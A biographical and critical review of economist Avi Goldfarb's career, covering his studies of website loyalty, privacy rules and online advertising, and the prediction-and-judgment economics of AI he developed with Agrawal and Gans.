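# Avi Goldfarb: career, collaborators and main works

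## Education, appointments and institutional roles

Avi Goldfarb is an economist at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management who studies how digital technology changes markets. Outside his field, he is best known for *Prediction Machines* (2018) and *Power and Prediction* (2022), books on the economics of artificial intelligence that he wrote with his colleagues Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans.

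### An economist in a marketing department

Goldfarb earned an honours degree in economics from Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, in 1997, winning the department's medal and a prize for the best thesis. He then earned a master's degree (1999) and a doctorate (2002) in economics from Northwestern University. Rotman hired him in 2002 as an assistant professor of marketing and promoted him to associate professor in 2008 and full professor in 2012. These dates come from his curriculum vitae (Goldfarb, 2022), which also lists visiting posts at Boston University in 2008, Columbia in 2009 and Stanford in 2015–16.

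Academic marketing can suit an economist such as Goldfarb because the field's quantitative researchers use statistics and economic models to study why people choose one brand over another, how firms should price and whether advertising works. His doctoral topic was one of these questions, and at Rotman he has taught pricing, market research and digital marketing. He publishes in both economics and marketing journals, and since 2017 he has also been affiliated with the university's economics department.

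His dissertation, "Consumer and Firm Behavior in Advertising-Supported Internet Markets", was about websites that are free to visitors and funded by advertising, as the big web portals were around 2000. Robert Porter, a specialist in how firms compete, chaired the committee. The other members were Shane Greenstein, who studies the economics of computing and the internet, and Charles Manski, an econometrician known for his work on what data can and cannot reveal about cause and effect. Greenstein became one of Goldfarb's most frequent co-authors.

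A company called Plurimus gave Goldfarb a research fellowship in 2000–01 and supplied him with clickstream data, a log of every website that a household visits. In *State Dependence at Internet Portals*, Goldfarb (2006) used the data to study whether people return to a portal because they like it or because they used it last time. He had nearly 1,000 observations for each household, enough to run a separate regression for each one. He found that switching portals inconvenienced users, even though competing portals were a click away, and that the resulting loyalty drove a large fraction of portal visits.

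### What seven websites lost by going dark

A teenage hacker's denial-of-service attacks provided another way to study loyalty. On February 7, 2000, the hacker, who used the name mafiaboy, knocked Yahoo offline for about three hours by flooding it with so much traffic that ordinary visitors could not get in. Over the next two days he did the same to Amazon, Buy.com, CNN.com, eBay, E*Trade and ZDNet. For an economist, this was a natural experiment because the attacks shut some people out of a website but not others, for reasons unrelated to what any of them thought of it.

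In *Switching Websites After a Denial of Service Attack* (2003), an early version of an article he published three years later, Goldfarb followed 2,651 households from late December 1999 to the end of March 2000. The log recorded more than 3.2 million visits, with arrival times to the second. It did not record failed visits, so it could not be used to identify households that had tried Yahoo on the afternoon of the attack and given up.

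Goldfarb estimated the probability that each household had tried to visit the attacked site. If a household normally makes a share *P* of its visits to that site, and it visited *n* other sites during the attack, the probability is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. Household 237, for example, had made 41 percent of its earlier visits to Yahoo and visited two other sites while Yahoo was down, so its probability was 0.65. For a household that was offline during the attack, the probability is zero.

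He then took each household's share of visits to the attacked site, relative to its competitors, before and after the attack, and fitted a simple equation:

share after − share before = constant + α × (probability of having met the attack) + error

Subtracting the earlier share removes the effect of a household's settled tastes. The constant absorbs changes common to all households, such as a general drift away from a site, because households that never encountered the attack show that drift too. α then measures the extra change among households that the attack probably shut out. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and Goldfarb has used related methods ever since, including in his advertising and privacy studies with the economist Catherine Tucker.

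Six of the seven sites lost visits over the following seven weeks. When the probability that a household had encountered the attack rose by one standard deviation, Yahoo's share of that household's visits fell by 1.25 percentage points. For the other five sites, the estimated drop ranged from 0.7 points (CNN.com) to 3.2 (eBay). In a second model, the average household's chance of choosing Yahoo fell from 33.1 to 30.6 percent if it had certainly encountered the attack. E*Trade's customers kept using the site, where they had accounts that would have been a chore to move.

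Some of these numbers are fragile. During the attack on Yahoo, 401 of the households were browsing portals, but only 10 were on sites in eBay's category when eBay was attacked, and 16 were on sites in ZDNet's category when ZDNet was attacked. In the second model, Amazon and ZDNet gained visitors, which Goldfarb attributed to flaws in the model. News outlets also disagreed about when the attacks began and ended. Goldfarb preferred the times from the technology site CNET, and when he switched to those in *New York Newsday*, only Buy.com's loss remained statistically significant. He explained that the *Newsday* windows were too wide and included households that had not encountered an attack. That explanation fits most of the sites well, but it fits Yahoo less well because its two windows are equally long and start five minutes apart.

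In *The medium-term effects of unavailability*, Goldfarb (2006) examined why people stayed away from Yahoo after the attack. They might have come to think of it as unreliable, or they might have tried a rival and got used to it. If they thought less of Yahoo, all its rivals should gain in proportion to their existing shares, but if habit kept them away, the rival that a household used during the attack should gain more than the rest. Goldfarb attributed 51 percent of Yahoo's loss to this habit, or lock-in, and found that it wore off much faster than the damage to Yahoo's reputation. In the earlier version he had found signs of lock-in at free sites but not at shops, so he advised free sites to run a short promotion to win people back, and shops to persuade customers that they had fixed their security.

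Every attack lasted less than four hours, and Goldfarb declined to guess the effect of a long shutdown. *Forbidden fruit or soured grapes* later examined websites that had barred users in the European Union, some for years. After full access returned, the sites' monthly visitors were between 44 and 61 percent below the earlier level. A shrinking market explained part of that fall, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the closure, but they are in the same direction as Goldfarb's.

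### Editorial posts, awards and the Rotman Chair

Goldfarb co-edited the *Journal of Economics and Management Strategy* from 2008 to 2015, was an associate editor of *Management Science* from 2010 to 2015, and was a senior editor of *Marketing Science* from 2016 to 2021. In 2018, an article he wrote with Tucker on online display advertising won a long-term impact prize from the INFORMS Society of Marketing Science. The society elected him a Fellow in 2026, according to his profile at the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research centre where he is an affiliate. He testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in 2019 on privacy and competition in digital advertising, and has testified to Canada's House of Commons on a proposed AI law. Rotman gave him its teaching award six times between 2003 and 2014.

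Goldfarb has held the Rotman Chair in Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare since October 2018, when the Rotman School of Management named him its first holder. A gift that year from the Rotman family, for whom the school is named, funded this chair and two others. It also paid for research and teaching on problems in the health sector, and for scholarships and leadership training for people who work in it. Tiff Macklem, then the dean, said that Goldfarb would use the chair to explore AI in healthcare. The choice was based on his recently published book *Prediction Machines* and his earlier research on how computerized records affect hospital costs.

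### The Creative Destruction Lab

Goldfarb wrote that book with Agrawal and Gans, who also work at Rotman. Agrawal, a professor of strategic management, joined the school in 2003 and has published with Goldfarb since 2008. Gans is an Australian economist specializing in applied game theory and innovation. He earned his doctorate at Stanford, taught at Melbourne Business School until 2011 and holds a chair in technical innovation and entrepreneurship at Rotman. All three have had roles at the Creative Destruction Lab (CDL), a non-profit programme for science-based startups that Agrawal founded at Rotman in 2012.

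The Creative Destruction Lab (CDL) is based on the idea that first-time founders often know their science but not much about running a company. Experienced entrepreneurs and investors have that knowledge, but founders can seldom buy it without also selling them part of the business. The lab calls this a "failure in the market for judgment", using judgment in the everyday sense of knowing what to do next. CDL charges no fee and takes no shares, according to Communitech's short profile of the programme, *Creative Destruction Lab*.

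Goldfarb and seven co-authors describe the lab and its records in a working paper, number 34127 in the series of the National Bureau of Economic Research. Sariri, Gatov and colleagues (2025), in *Database, Methodological Tools, and Research Opportunities*, count roughly 15,000 applicants and nearly 2,000 mentors. In a draft from December 2024, Sariri and colleagues go through the programme step by step:

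- Startups from anywhere in the world apply and sit through a business interview and a technical one. CDL assigns those it admits to a site and a field, such as artificial intelligence in Toronto or health in Berlin.
- Over nine months the founders attend up to four full-day sessions, about eight weeks apart. A week before each one, mentors receive a dossier with the three goals that the founders propose for the next eight weeks.
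- In the morning the founders meet four to six mentors in private, and two of the mentors suggest changes to the goals. In the afternoon a professor chairs a debate in front of the whole group, and the founders leave it with a final list.
- In the evening the founders leave the room. The chair goes through the startups one at a time and asks which mentors will give four hours of their own time to help. If no hand goes up, the startup is out.

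The average startup lasts 2.9 sessions and receives about 22 hours of mentoring between them. By September 2024 the 3,565 companies admitted since 2012 had raised US$9.3 billion, and their combined valuation was about US$30 billion. Where the records lack the founders' ownership share, the valuation is an estimate, set at four times the sum raised. Not all of that can be credited to CDL. Only 789 of the companies, or 22 percent, raised money after joining. Nearly half of the startups said they had raised more than $500,000 before they arrived, and 69 percent had been through other startup programmes. The show of hands also weeds out companies that no mentor believes in, so the success of the survivors cannot by itself show what the mentoring achieved. Amir Sariri, the paper's lead author, has studied that causal question separately.

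Goldfarb has been the lab's chief data scientist since 2015. In the disclosures to the working paper by Sariri and colleagues, he states that the CDL data set is one of his responsibilities in that job. As principal investigator, he supervises the staff who collect the data and prepare it for researchers. They link about 200 tables, ranging from a startup's patents and monthly spending to word-for-word transcripts of the afternoon debates. Outside academics can apply to use the records if they have a research proposal, ethics approval from their own university and signed confidentiality agreements. CDL gives them only the tables their project needs, after staff delete names and contact details and software replaces any name left in the free text with a code. Founders and mentors can opt out, though by the end of 2024 only eight startups had asked the lab to delete their data.

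As of 2026, Goldfarb is chief data scientist at the Creative Destruction Lab (CDL), according to his disclosure statement from that year. CDL's newer staff list also gives him only that title and names Avni Shah as site lead in Toronto. An older CDL list has Goldfarb in both roles, and *Prof. Avi Goldfarb*, a page from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's business school, where he is a Distinguished Fellow, lists him as the Toronto site lead.

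### The National Bureau of Economic Research

Goldfarb has been a research associate at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) since 2014. The NBER is a US non-profit that links academic economists and issues their working papers, usually well before journals publish them. In 2017, when few economists had written about machine learning, Goldfarb became co-leader of the NBER's initiative on the economics of AI. The Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy, funded the initiative through grants for 2018–21 and 2021–23, with Goldfarb as principal investigator. He still listed Sloan among his funders in 2026.

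The initiative holds a yearly conference, which Goldfarb has helped organize from the start. In 2019 he, Agrawal and Gans edited a collection, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*. He co-wrote two of its chapters, one with his fellow editors on prediction and judgment and one with Dan Trefler on trade. Organizers help decide which questions a young field takes up, so this work should count toward his influence on the economics of AI, alongside his papers. He had earlier edited *Economic Analysis of the Digital Economy* (2015) with Greenstein and Tucker, and since 2021 he has co-led the NBER's initiative on digital economics.

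### Clients, court cases and investments

Goldfarb also earns money from the industries he studies. Since 2019 he has run a consulting company, Goldfarb Analytics Corporation, which advises organizations on digital and AI strategy and works on legal cases involving large technology companies. He listed his interests in the disclosures to a 2026 working paper with Gans. His clients have included Meta, Microsoft, Adobe, the Canadian banks CIBC and RBC, the US Federal Trade Commission and Canada's Competition Bureau. He was an expert witness for the video game company Epic Games in its Australian cases against Google and Apple. He sits on the scientific advisory board of EnvisionX Capital, a venture capital firm, and has invested in several AI startups. He also holds shares in many large technology companies as part of a broader portfolio.

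Two groups of these interests bear directly on the research. The first concerns advertising and privacy. Goldfarb has advised Meta, which depends on targeted advertising, and has worked on competition and privacy in advertising technology for the consultancies Cornerstone Research and Keystone Strategy. Cornerstone Research's expert listing, *Avi Goldfarb*, gives his fields as ad targeting, search advertising and consumer privacy, which are nearly the same as his academic ones. An earlier research award, which Google and the advertising group WPP gave to Tucker and Goldfarb in 2009, matters more for his best-known papers on the subject, published in 2011. One of those papers reports that European privacy rules made online advertising less effective, a finding useful to companies that oppose such rules. His work for two competition regulators, and against Google and Apple in court, makes it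 hard to portray him as favoring the industry, but a reader of the privacy studies should know about the award.

The second group concerns AI. Goldfarb owns stakes in AI startups, advises a venture fund and sells advice on AI strategy, so he stands to gain if businesses adopt the technology, and he writes books telling managers how to do so. These interests are also relevant to his writing on regulation. Gans is in a similar position. He receives book royalties and pay from CDL, owns shares in startups and co-founded a company, All Day TA. The bank work and the Epic cases have much less to do with the theory of AI, though the Epic cases relate to Goldfarb's research on competition between digital platforms.

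## Research on the internet economy with Catherine Tucker and others

Catherine Tucker is the Sloan Distinguished Professor of Management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and, like Goldfarb, a research associate at the NBER. The American Marketing Association (2018) gave her and Anja Lambrecht its O'Dell award for an article on retargeting, or showing people ads for products they have already looked at. Goldfarb's dissertation was about websites funded by advertising. With Tucker, he began studying the ads themselves, and the two published six articles and chapters together in 2011 alone, according to his publications list.

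### What European privacy rules did to banner ads

A European Union directive of 2002 made it harder for advertisers to track people across websites. Sites could use "web bugs", invisible one-pixel pieces of code, to track visitors from page to page only if the visitors knew about it, and they had to explain clearly what their cookies were for. A carmaker, for example, had less data for showing ads only to people who had been reading about cars on other sites. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK put the directive into national law between December 2003 and the summer of 2004.

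In *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (2011), Goldfarb and Tucker treated those laws as a natural experiment. A market research company gave them data from its tests of 9,596 ad campaigns in ten countries from 2001 to 2008, with 3.3 million survey responses. For each campaign, the company showed the ad to a random half of the advertiser's target audience and showed the other half a placebo, usually an ad for a non-profit. It then used a pop-up survey to ask both groups how likely they were to buy the product. The ad's effect is the difference between the two groups in the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

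| Effect of seeing the ad, in percentage points | Before the laws | After the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Websites in the five EU countries | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Websites in the five other countries | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Europeans visiting non-EU websites | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Non-Europeans visiting EU websites | 3.2 | −0.6 |

The last two rows help test another explanation, that Europeans had simply grown tired of online ads. Europeans still responded to ads on non-European sites, while non-Europeans stopped responding to ads on European sites, so the change seems to be due to the websites rather than the people. After controlling for each campaign, for age, income and other traits, and for trends outside Europe, Goldfarb and Tucker estimated that an ad would have raised purchase intent by 2.63 points without the laws, and that the laws reduced that increase by 1.71 points, the 65 percent drop for which the paper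 is known.

The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. Only about 900 of the campaigns were European, and the 1.71-point estimate has a standard error of 0.71, so the true loss could plausibly be from 0.3 to 3.1 points. Companies also disagreed about what the directive required. Some lawyers told clients not to store visitors' internet addresses without consent, while an attorney at a large advertising provider told Goldfarb and Tucker that an opt-out was enough. The estimate therefore reflects how firms interpreted the law, including any excess caution. It is based on what people said they would buy, and the data did not include ad prices or the websites' revenue. Goldfarb and Tucker calculated that similar rules could reduce American spending on such ads from $8 billion to $2.8 billion, but they called this a worst case.

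The losses varied by type of site and size of ad. On news sites and other general sites, ads lost their whole effect, while on specialized sites the drop was too small to distinguish from zero. This makes sense, since anyone reading a cruise website has already shown an interest in cruises. Small ads lost most of their effect and very large ones lost none, so the authors suggested that privacy rules might push advertisers toward bigger and more intrusive ads.

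### Two improvements that cancel out

Intrusive ads are the subject of their other well-known paper from that year. Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Online Display Advertising*, used similar randomized tests of 2,892 campaigns to compare two ways of improving on a plain banner. An advertiser can target the ad by placing it on a site with matching content, such as a cruise ad on a travel site. Or it can make the ad obtrusive, with a pop-up, a video that starts by itself or a picture that takes over the page. This time they counted only people who said they were "very likely" to buy, about one in five. Adding up their estimates gives the following effects for a single viewing:

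| Rise in "very likely to buy", in percentage points | Plain ad | Obtrusive ad |
|---|---|---|
| Site on another subject | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Site matching the product | 1.41 | 0.72 |

Matching an ad to a website's content and making it more obtrusive each work alone, but together they do worse than either one. Goldfarb and Tucker treated the combination as no better than a plain banner, and estimated that advertisers who replaced such ads with plain ones could cut their spending by about 5 percent without making their advertising less effective. The pattern also held among ads that had run on both matching and non-matching sites, where the quality of the ad was the same, so it probably didn't arise because companies with weak ads were more likely to combine the two methods.

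It is harder to establish why ads work less well when they are both obtrusive and matched to a site's content. Forgetting does not explain it, because people remembered the obtrusive ads on matching sites. Goldfarb and Tucker proposed that an obtrusive ad makes people ask why it is there, and that people who notice the targeting feel manipulated. The penalty for combining the methods should then be larger among people who guard their privacy, and it was 2.1 points among respondents who had refused to state their income and 1.0 among the rest. It was also 7.9 points for over-the-counter medicines and 1.7 for packaged food. But nobody asked the respondents whether they felt manipulated, and a published commentary, *When Is Less More, and How Much More?*, called the privacy explanation "preliminary evidence" while praising the study as groundbreaking.

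The result helps explain why Google did so well with AdSense, which places plain text ads next to related content. The paper also won the 2018 long-term impact prize, which was open to marketing papers published in INFORMS journals between 2008 and 2012, according to the Rotman School of Management's *Research by Rotman School Marketing Faculty Honoured for Long Term Impact* (2018).

### Five costs that digital technology lowers

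By the late 2010s, economists had written hundreds of papers on the internet. In *Digital Economics*, Goldfarb and Tucker (2019) organized them around five costs that fall when people store information as bits.

- Search costs, the costs of looking for information. An early study found that online shops sold the same books and CDs for substantially less than ordinary shops, since customers could compare prices easily.
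- Replication costs. Another reader of Wikipedia costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from the other readers.
- Transportation costs. Information travels any distance almost free, which weakens local rules. In earlier work, Goldfarb and Tucker had found that online ads were most effective in places that banned offline advertising.
- Tracking costs, the costs of connecting a person with information about them. A news site can record who reads its travel pages and show those readers ads for cruises.
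- Verification costs. A buyer can check a stranger's ratings on a site such as eBay before sending money.

Goldfarb and Tucker argued that the internet economy does not require new economic theory, because economists already had models of search, distance and reputation and could use them to study what happens as a cost falls toward zero. The simplest versions of those models sometimes failed, however. Easy comparison should have brought the prices of identical goods closer together, but online prices stayed far apart. One reason is that sellers decide what is easy to find. Memory-chip retailers advertised a cheap product on a price-comparison site, then showed visitors more expensive ones. Other sellers hid their shipping fees until the last page.

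### Who gained from the internet

Goldfarb and other co-authors tested twice whether people and places far from the centre catch up when distance matters less, and the results differed. In *Restructuring Research* (2008), he and Agrawal studied Bitnet, a network that linked universities before the commercial internet. Middle-ranked universities that joined it wrote more papers with top-ranked ones, so the network brought more people into leading research. But the gain was concentrated in pairs of universities in the same area, which suggests that electronic messages worked best between people who could also meet.

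*The Internet and Local Wages* (2012), written with Chris Forman and Shane Greenstein, reports a less encouraging result. From 1995 to 2000, wages grew faster in US counties where businesses made heavier use of advanced internet technology, but mainly in counties that were already well off, with large, educated populations and many firms that relied on computing. Both papers report associations, so other advantages of those universities and counties may explain part of the pattern. According to Goldfarb's summary of a study he wrote with Jeffrey Prince, richer Americans were more likely to get an internet connection, but poorer Americans spent more time online. Goldfarb later drew on this period to argue that technology that augments workers can increase inequality.

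### Why people share everything or nothing

*Digital Hermits* (Miklos-Thal, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023) uses a mathematical model to work out a further consequence of cheap tracking. Suppose you don't mind a company knowing what groceries you buy, but you do mind it knowing your religion. You would naturally share your grocery purchases and withhold your religion. The paper explains why this stops working.

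At first the company does not know how groceries and religion are related, so your shopping list reveals nothing about your religion. Each person who shares both facts helps the company learn the correlation, which it can then apply to everyone else. The leakage, *L*, is the share of the company's uncertainty about your secret that your harmless data removes. It starts at zero and rises with each person who shares both facts, by a little less each time.

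Now let *v* be how much you value keeping the secret, and suppose the company offers one price for the harmless data and another for the sensitive data. Your three choices are worth:

- share nothing: 0
- share only the harmless data: harmless price − *v* × *L*
- share everything: harmless price + sensitive price − *v*

As *L* rises, the middle option gets worse and the other two stay the same. If both prices are 1 and people's values of *v* are spread evenly from 0 to 3, then at an *L* of zero a third of people share everything and the rest share only the harmless data. When *L* reaches 0.4, about 56 percent share everything, 17 percent share nothing and 28 percent remain in between. At 0.5 the middle group is gone. People who care a lot about privacy have become "digital hermits" who share nothing, and everyone else shares everything because the company can guess their secrets anyway.

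When Miklos-Thal and colleagues let the company adjust its prices, it paid more for the harmless data and more in total for both kinds, but the share of hermits still grew. A patient company would slow its data collection, because what it learns now raises the price it must pay later customers. The result depends on the assumption that the company learns nothing from a refusal to share. An insurer might well draw conclusions from a refusal, and being a hermit would then offer less protection than it does in the model.

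Language models can draw such inferences from ordinary writing. In a 2026 interview with Justified Posteriors, *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, the hosts asked Goldfarb what these models mean for privacy regulation. He first answered "nothing", then changed his mind because the models can connect scattered pieces of information about a person. He said online anonymity will therefore decline and the hermits will become "hermit-ier". He expected more demand for privacy laws, but also more demand for laws that let data flow, since AI agents will give people new ways to benefit from their own data. He did not know which demand would be stronger.

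### The Senate testimony and the value of privacy

Goldfarb testified at a US Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on digital advertising in May 2019. His main message was "Privacy is not free, but it is valuable." In *Testimony*, Goldfarb (2019) told the senators that privacy rules can slow innovation, because companies use data to improve their products. The rules can also protect large companies from competition, because a big platform can afford lawyers and already has plenty of its own data, while a startup may need to pool data with others. As remedies, he suggested data portability, which lets customers take their data from one company to another, and consistent rules, so that a company that satisfies the strictest jurisdiction also satisfies the rest.

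Goldfarb (2019), in *Responses to Questions for the Record*, acknowledged that he had not yet seen evidence that portability was working in Europe. He still preferred it to stopping companies such as Google from combining data across their own services, and he thought antitrust enforcement was the better tool against harm from consolidation.

Senator Cory Booker asked about a finding by the economist Alessandro Acquisti that targeted advertising raised revenue by only about 4 percent. Goldfarb replied that the advertising networks might be keeping most of the gain, or that targeting might make publishers compete harder and so lower the price of ads. He thought targeting probably did work. These answers are reasonable, but they expose a gap in his testimony. He had cited the 65 percent drop and said that the European rules had probably hurt the region's ad-supported software industry. The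 study behind that figure measured whether ads persuaded people, and if publishers receive little of the money from targeting, they may not lose much when ads become far less persuasive.

A more basic objection is that advertising effectiveness doesn't measure privacy, which the rules were meant to protect. If people dislike being tracked online, weaker ads may mean the directive worked. A precise estimate of the harm to advertising, but not of the benefit to privacy, can easily make regulation look like a mistake. Such estimates also reach policy debates. Acquisti (2024) observes in *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads*, written for a book Goldfarb and Tucker edited, that policymakers and regulators now often mention the value of personal data.

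In 2011, Goldfarb and Tucker accepted that the costs must be weighed against privacy as a fundamental right and against people's dislike of sharing personal details with strangers, but they did not quantify either. In the Senate, Goldfarb pointed to people who block ads or refuse to answer surveys as evidence that privacy matters to them. He wanted the strongest protection where disclosure can do lasting harm, as with genetic data, which can affect the job and insurance prospects of a person and their relatives for decades. His example of less harmful data was a search for a Harry Potter book, which leads to a few weeks of Harry Potter ads.

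His later work makes a stronger case for regulation. Goldfarb and Que (2023), in *The Economics of Digital Privacy*, argue that if data affected only the person who shares it, governments would have little to do beyond keeping markets competitive and consumers informed. When one person's data reveals information about someone else, as in *Digital Hermits*, that gives governments a reason for targeted rules. But they define digital privacy as a restriction on the flow of data and set aside ideas such as autonomy and the right to be let alone, which matter most to people who regard privacy as a right.

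## The theory of AI as cheaper prediction, with Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans

In his internet research, Goldfarb studied what happens when search, copying and tracking become cheap. He, Agrawal and Gans applied the same method to AI in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), a short article for the *Harvard Business Review* website. They argued that recent AI is a prediction technology, so its economic effects will come from making prediction cheaper. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from the data one has. This includes diagnoses as well as sales forecasts, because a doctor uses scans and blood tests to infer an illness the patient already has.

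### Cheap arithmetic and cheap prediction

They compared AI to the semiconductor, which made arithmetic cheap. Accountants and data analysts already did a lot of arithmetic, so their work got cheaper. Engineers then began using arithmetic for tasks that had been done without it, such as photography, which had depended on film and chemicals. They expected cheap prediction to help likewise with inventory and demand forecasting, and then with problems that nobody had thought of as prediction, such as driving. Programmers could not write a rule for everything that might happen on a city street, so they recorded millions of miles of human driving and trained software to predict what a human driver would do.

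When the price of one thing falls, the value of others also changes. Digital photography made camera hardware more valuable and film chemicals less so. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb divided every activity into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcome to find the complements of prediction, which become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. When a patient comes in with pain, the X-rays are data, and the diagnosis and the likely result of each treatment are predictions. Weighing those results against the patient's age and family life is judgment. The three economists expected human prediction to lose value and human judgment to gain it, and concluded that AI "does not spell doom for human jobs".

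*Prediction Machines* (2018) developed the argument for managers. In his 2026 interview with Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb summarized the book in three ideas: AI lowers the cost of prediction, people will find unexpected uses for it, and data and judgment are its complements. The White House's *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a chapter of that year's Economic Report of the President, cites the book when explaining what AI systems do.

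### What judgment adds

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb set out the theory formally in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019). In a standard model of choice under uncertainty, a person picks an action *x* without knowing the state of the world *θ*, but does know the payoff *u*(*x*, *θ*) of each action in each state. The three economists drop the assumption that the person knows the payoffs. In their model, prediction gives information about the state, while judgment is the work of discovering the payoffs, which takes time and resources.

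They give the example of a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent, the choice would be easy. When it is uncertain, it also needs to judge how bad each kind of mistake would be. The chapter gives no figures, but suppose the bank loses $100 when it approves a fraudulent payment and $5 when it declines an honest one. If the chance of fraud is *p*, approving costs 100 × *p* on average and declining costs 5 × (1 − *p*), so the bank should decline when *p* exceeds 5/105, or about 4.8 percent. If a manager then points out that an offended customer may take their business elsewhere, and this raises the cost of declining an honest payment to $20, the threshold rises to 20/120, or about 16.7 percent. The bank should now approve a payment with a 10 percent chance of fraud, which it would have declined before, because its judgment of the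 costs has changed while the prediction has stayed the same.

The main model has two possible states and two actions. The safe action always pays the same amount. The risky one pays more than that in some states and less in others, and without judgment the decision maker doesn't know which. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the states are equally likely, the safe action pays 6, and the risky action has an even chance of paying 10 or 0 in each state. The average payoffs are then:

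| | No prediction | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 6 | 6 |
| Instant judgment | 7 | 8 |

In this model, a perfect prediction has no value without judgment. A decision maker who knows which state has arrived still doesn't know what the risky action would yield in it, so the safe action remains the best choice. With judgment alone, they take the risky action only if it is better than the safe one in both states. With prediction and judgment, they take it whenever it is better in the state that has arrived.

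Prediction and judgment are therefore complements in this example, but not always. Suppose that judgment takes time and only a fraction of the payoff survives each delay. If that fraction is below 0.75, judging isn't worth the wait even with a perfect prediction, so prediction adds nothing. From 0.75 to about 0.94, faster judgment makes prediction more valuable. Above 0.94, faster judgment makes prediction less valuable, because someone who judges that quickly can work out what to do in both states beforehand. Agrawal and colleagues prove this result in general, but in their introduction and conclusion they write that the two are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult, and leave out that they become substitutes when judgment is very easy.

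The chapter also contains a speculation about which work people will keep. Machines can handle common situations because someone has already worked out the best action and can program it. They can also handle the rarest and most confusing situations, because nobody knows a better response than a default rule. People would handle the situations in between, which a machine can identify but which come up too rarely for anyone to have worked out a response. Many economists had instead assumed that people would keep the most complex tasks.

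### Can a machine predict judgment?

This argument depends on an explicit assumption that discovering payoffs requires human understanding and "is not a prediction problem". The Columbia University economist Andrea Prat disputed this in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2018), a reply printed with the chapter. By Goldfarb's account, Prat objected that a machine with enough data on people's judgments can learn to predict those too.

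Gans had reposted the 2016 article on his blog, where readers made much the same point using the article's own example. They argued that software that predicts what a human driver would do has also learned the driver's judgment. One reader drew a useful distinction between predictions about the state of the world, which judgment complements, and predictions about what people would do, which replace judgment. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had conceded in the article that "some judgment tasks will even be reframed as a series of predictions".

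In the Justified Posteriors interview, Goldfarb largely accepted Prat's point, agreeing that prediction can take over judgment step by step, but he listed some obstacles. There may never be enough data on some kinds of judgment, and people's tastes change. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a person had chosen differently, so data cannot settle the matter without some model of cause and effect. When one of the hosts objected that humans have that problem too, Goldfarb agreed, and added that language models may be building such a model from their training data.

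Goldfarb had a better answer when the hosts asked about mistakes. In one example, a camera sees protesters carrying umbrellas, the software wrongly infers rain, the automatic sprinkler stays off, and the plants die. Goldfarb called this a failure of prediction. Judgment, for him, is deciding whether dead plants matter enough to pay for a better sensor or to run the sprinkler every day regardless. With a more accurate machine the question comes up less often, but someone must still decide whether 99.99 percent accuracy is good enough. One host replied that the model might already have that judgment too.

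Goldfarb said that in the extreme case, machines that exist to serve people will still need people to say what they want. That is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than his and his co-authors' 2016 prediction that judgment would become a more valuable skill, which made them optimistic about jobs. It is weaker because everyone knows something about their own wants, and an employer has no reason to pay a worker for having them.

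### From tasks to systems

Timothy Bresnahan, who helped develop the theory of general purpose technologies, took Goldfarb aside at an NBER summer meeting and told him that he hated the three economists' recent paper on AI and jobs. They had treated a job as a bundle of tasks and asked which ones a machine could do. Goldfarb says Bresnahan objected that meaningful change doesn't happen that way. He credits that conversation with starting their work on how whole organizations change.

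Electricity is the usual historical example. It was available in the 1880s but did not transform manufacturing until the 1920s, as Wyonch (2026) recounts in *From Hype to Output*, a report for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank. Factories had been built around steam engines that drove machines through belts. The large gains came when owners redesigned the factories around electric motors.

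In *Power and Prediction* (2022), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguish three ways of using AI. A point solution improves a decision that an organization already makes without changing anything else, as when a bank uses AI to flag suspicious payments more accurately but sends them to the same staff as before. An application solution makes a new decision possible, also without changing anything else. A system solution requires the organization to change other decisions that depend on the one AI has improved.

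*Exploring the impact of artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that better prediction lets people take riskier decisions and can make outcomes more variable. Their formal argument for why the rest of the organization matters starts from this observation. If a shop orders 100 coats every week, its warehouse, delivery drivers and sales staff can all plan around that number. With AI forecasts, the shop may order 40 coats one week and 200 the next. These orders fit demand better, but the warehouse, drivers and sales staff can no longer plan around a fixed number.

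In *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (2021), the three economists compare two ways to deal with this. An organization can split itself into independent modules, so that a change in one doesn't upset the others. This makes AI easier to adopt but gives up the benefits of close cooperation. Or it can keep its parts closely linked and coordinate them, so that warehouse staff learn of the 200 coats in time. When such coordination is possible, AI does better in the closely linked organization.

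This view has some independent support. McElheran (2025) reports firm-level evidence of a "productivity J-curve", in which productivity falls after a firm adopts AI and rises later. Firms that had to reorganize before they could benefit would show this pattern, but firms that were slow to learn the new tools might show it too. McElheran (2026) cites the theory of system-wide change as a reason to study whole firms instead of tasks, and notes that AI adoption has lagged expectations.

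In a 2023 conversation published by UX Magazine (2026), Goldfarb argued that resistance inside an organization is often a bigger barrier than the technology. He gave an example in the Justified Posteriors interview. The head of AI at a large healthcare organization told him that his job five years earlier had been to build tools. Now 20 or more people a week bring him a product, and he picks one or two. To choose well, he has to know which decisions the staff want to control, who can block a change, and who can't but would be miserable under it.

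### Hospitals and Canadian firms

Healthcare should be a good place to test these ideas, because much of medicine is prediction and many people have a say in how a hospital works. Goldfarb's publications list includes two papers on AI in healthcare. A 2020 paper with Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis uses online job postings, and a 2025 paper with Xianda (Henry) He and Teodoridis looks at patterns of AI adoption by hospitals.

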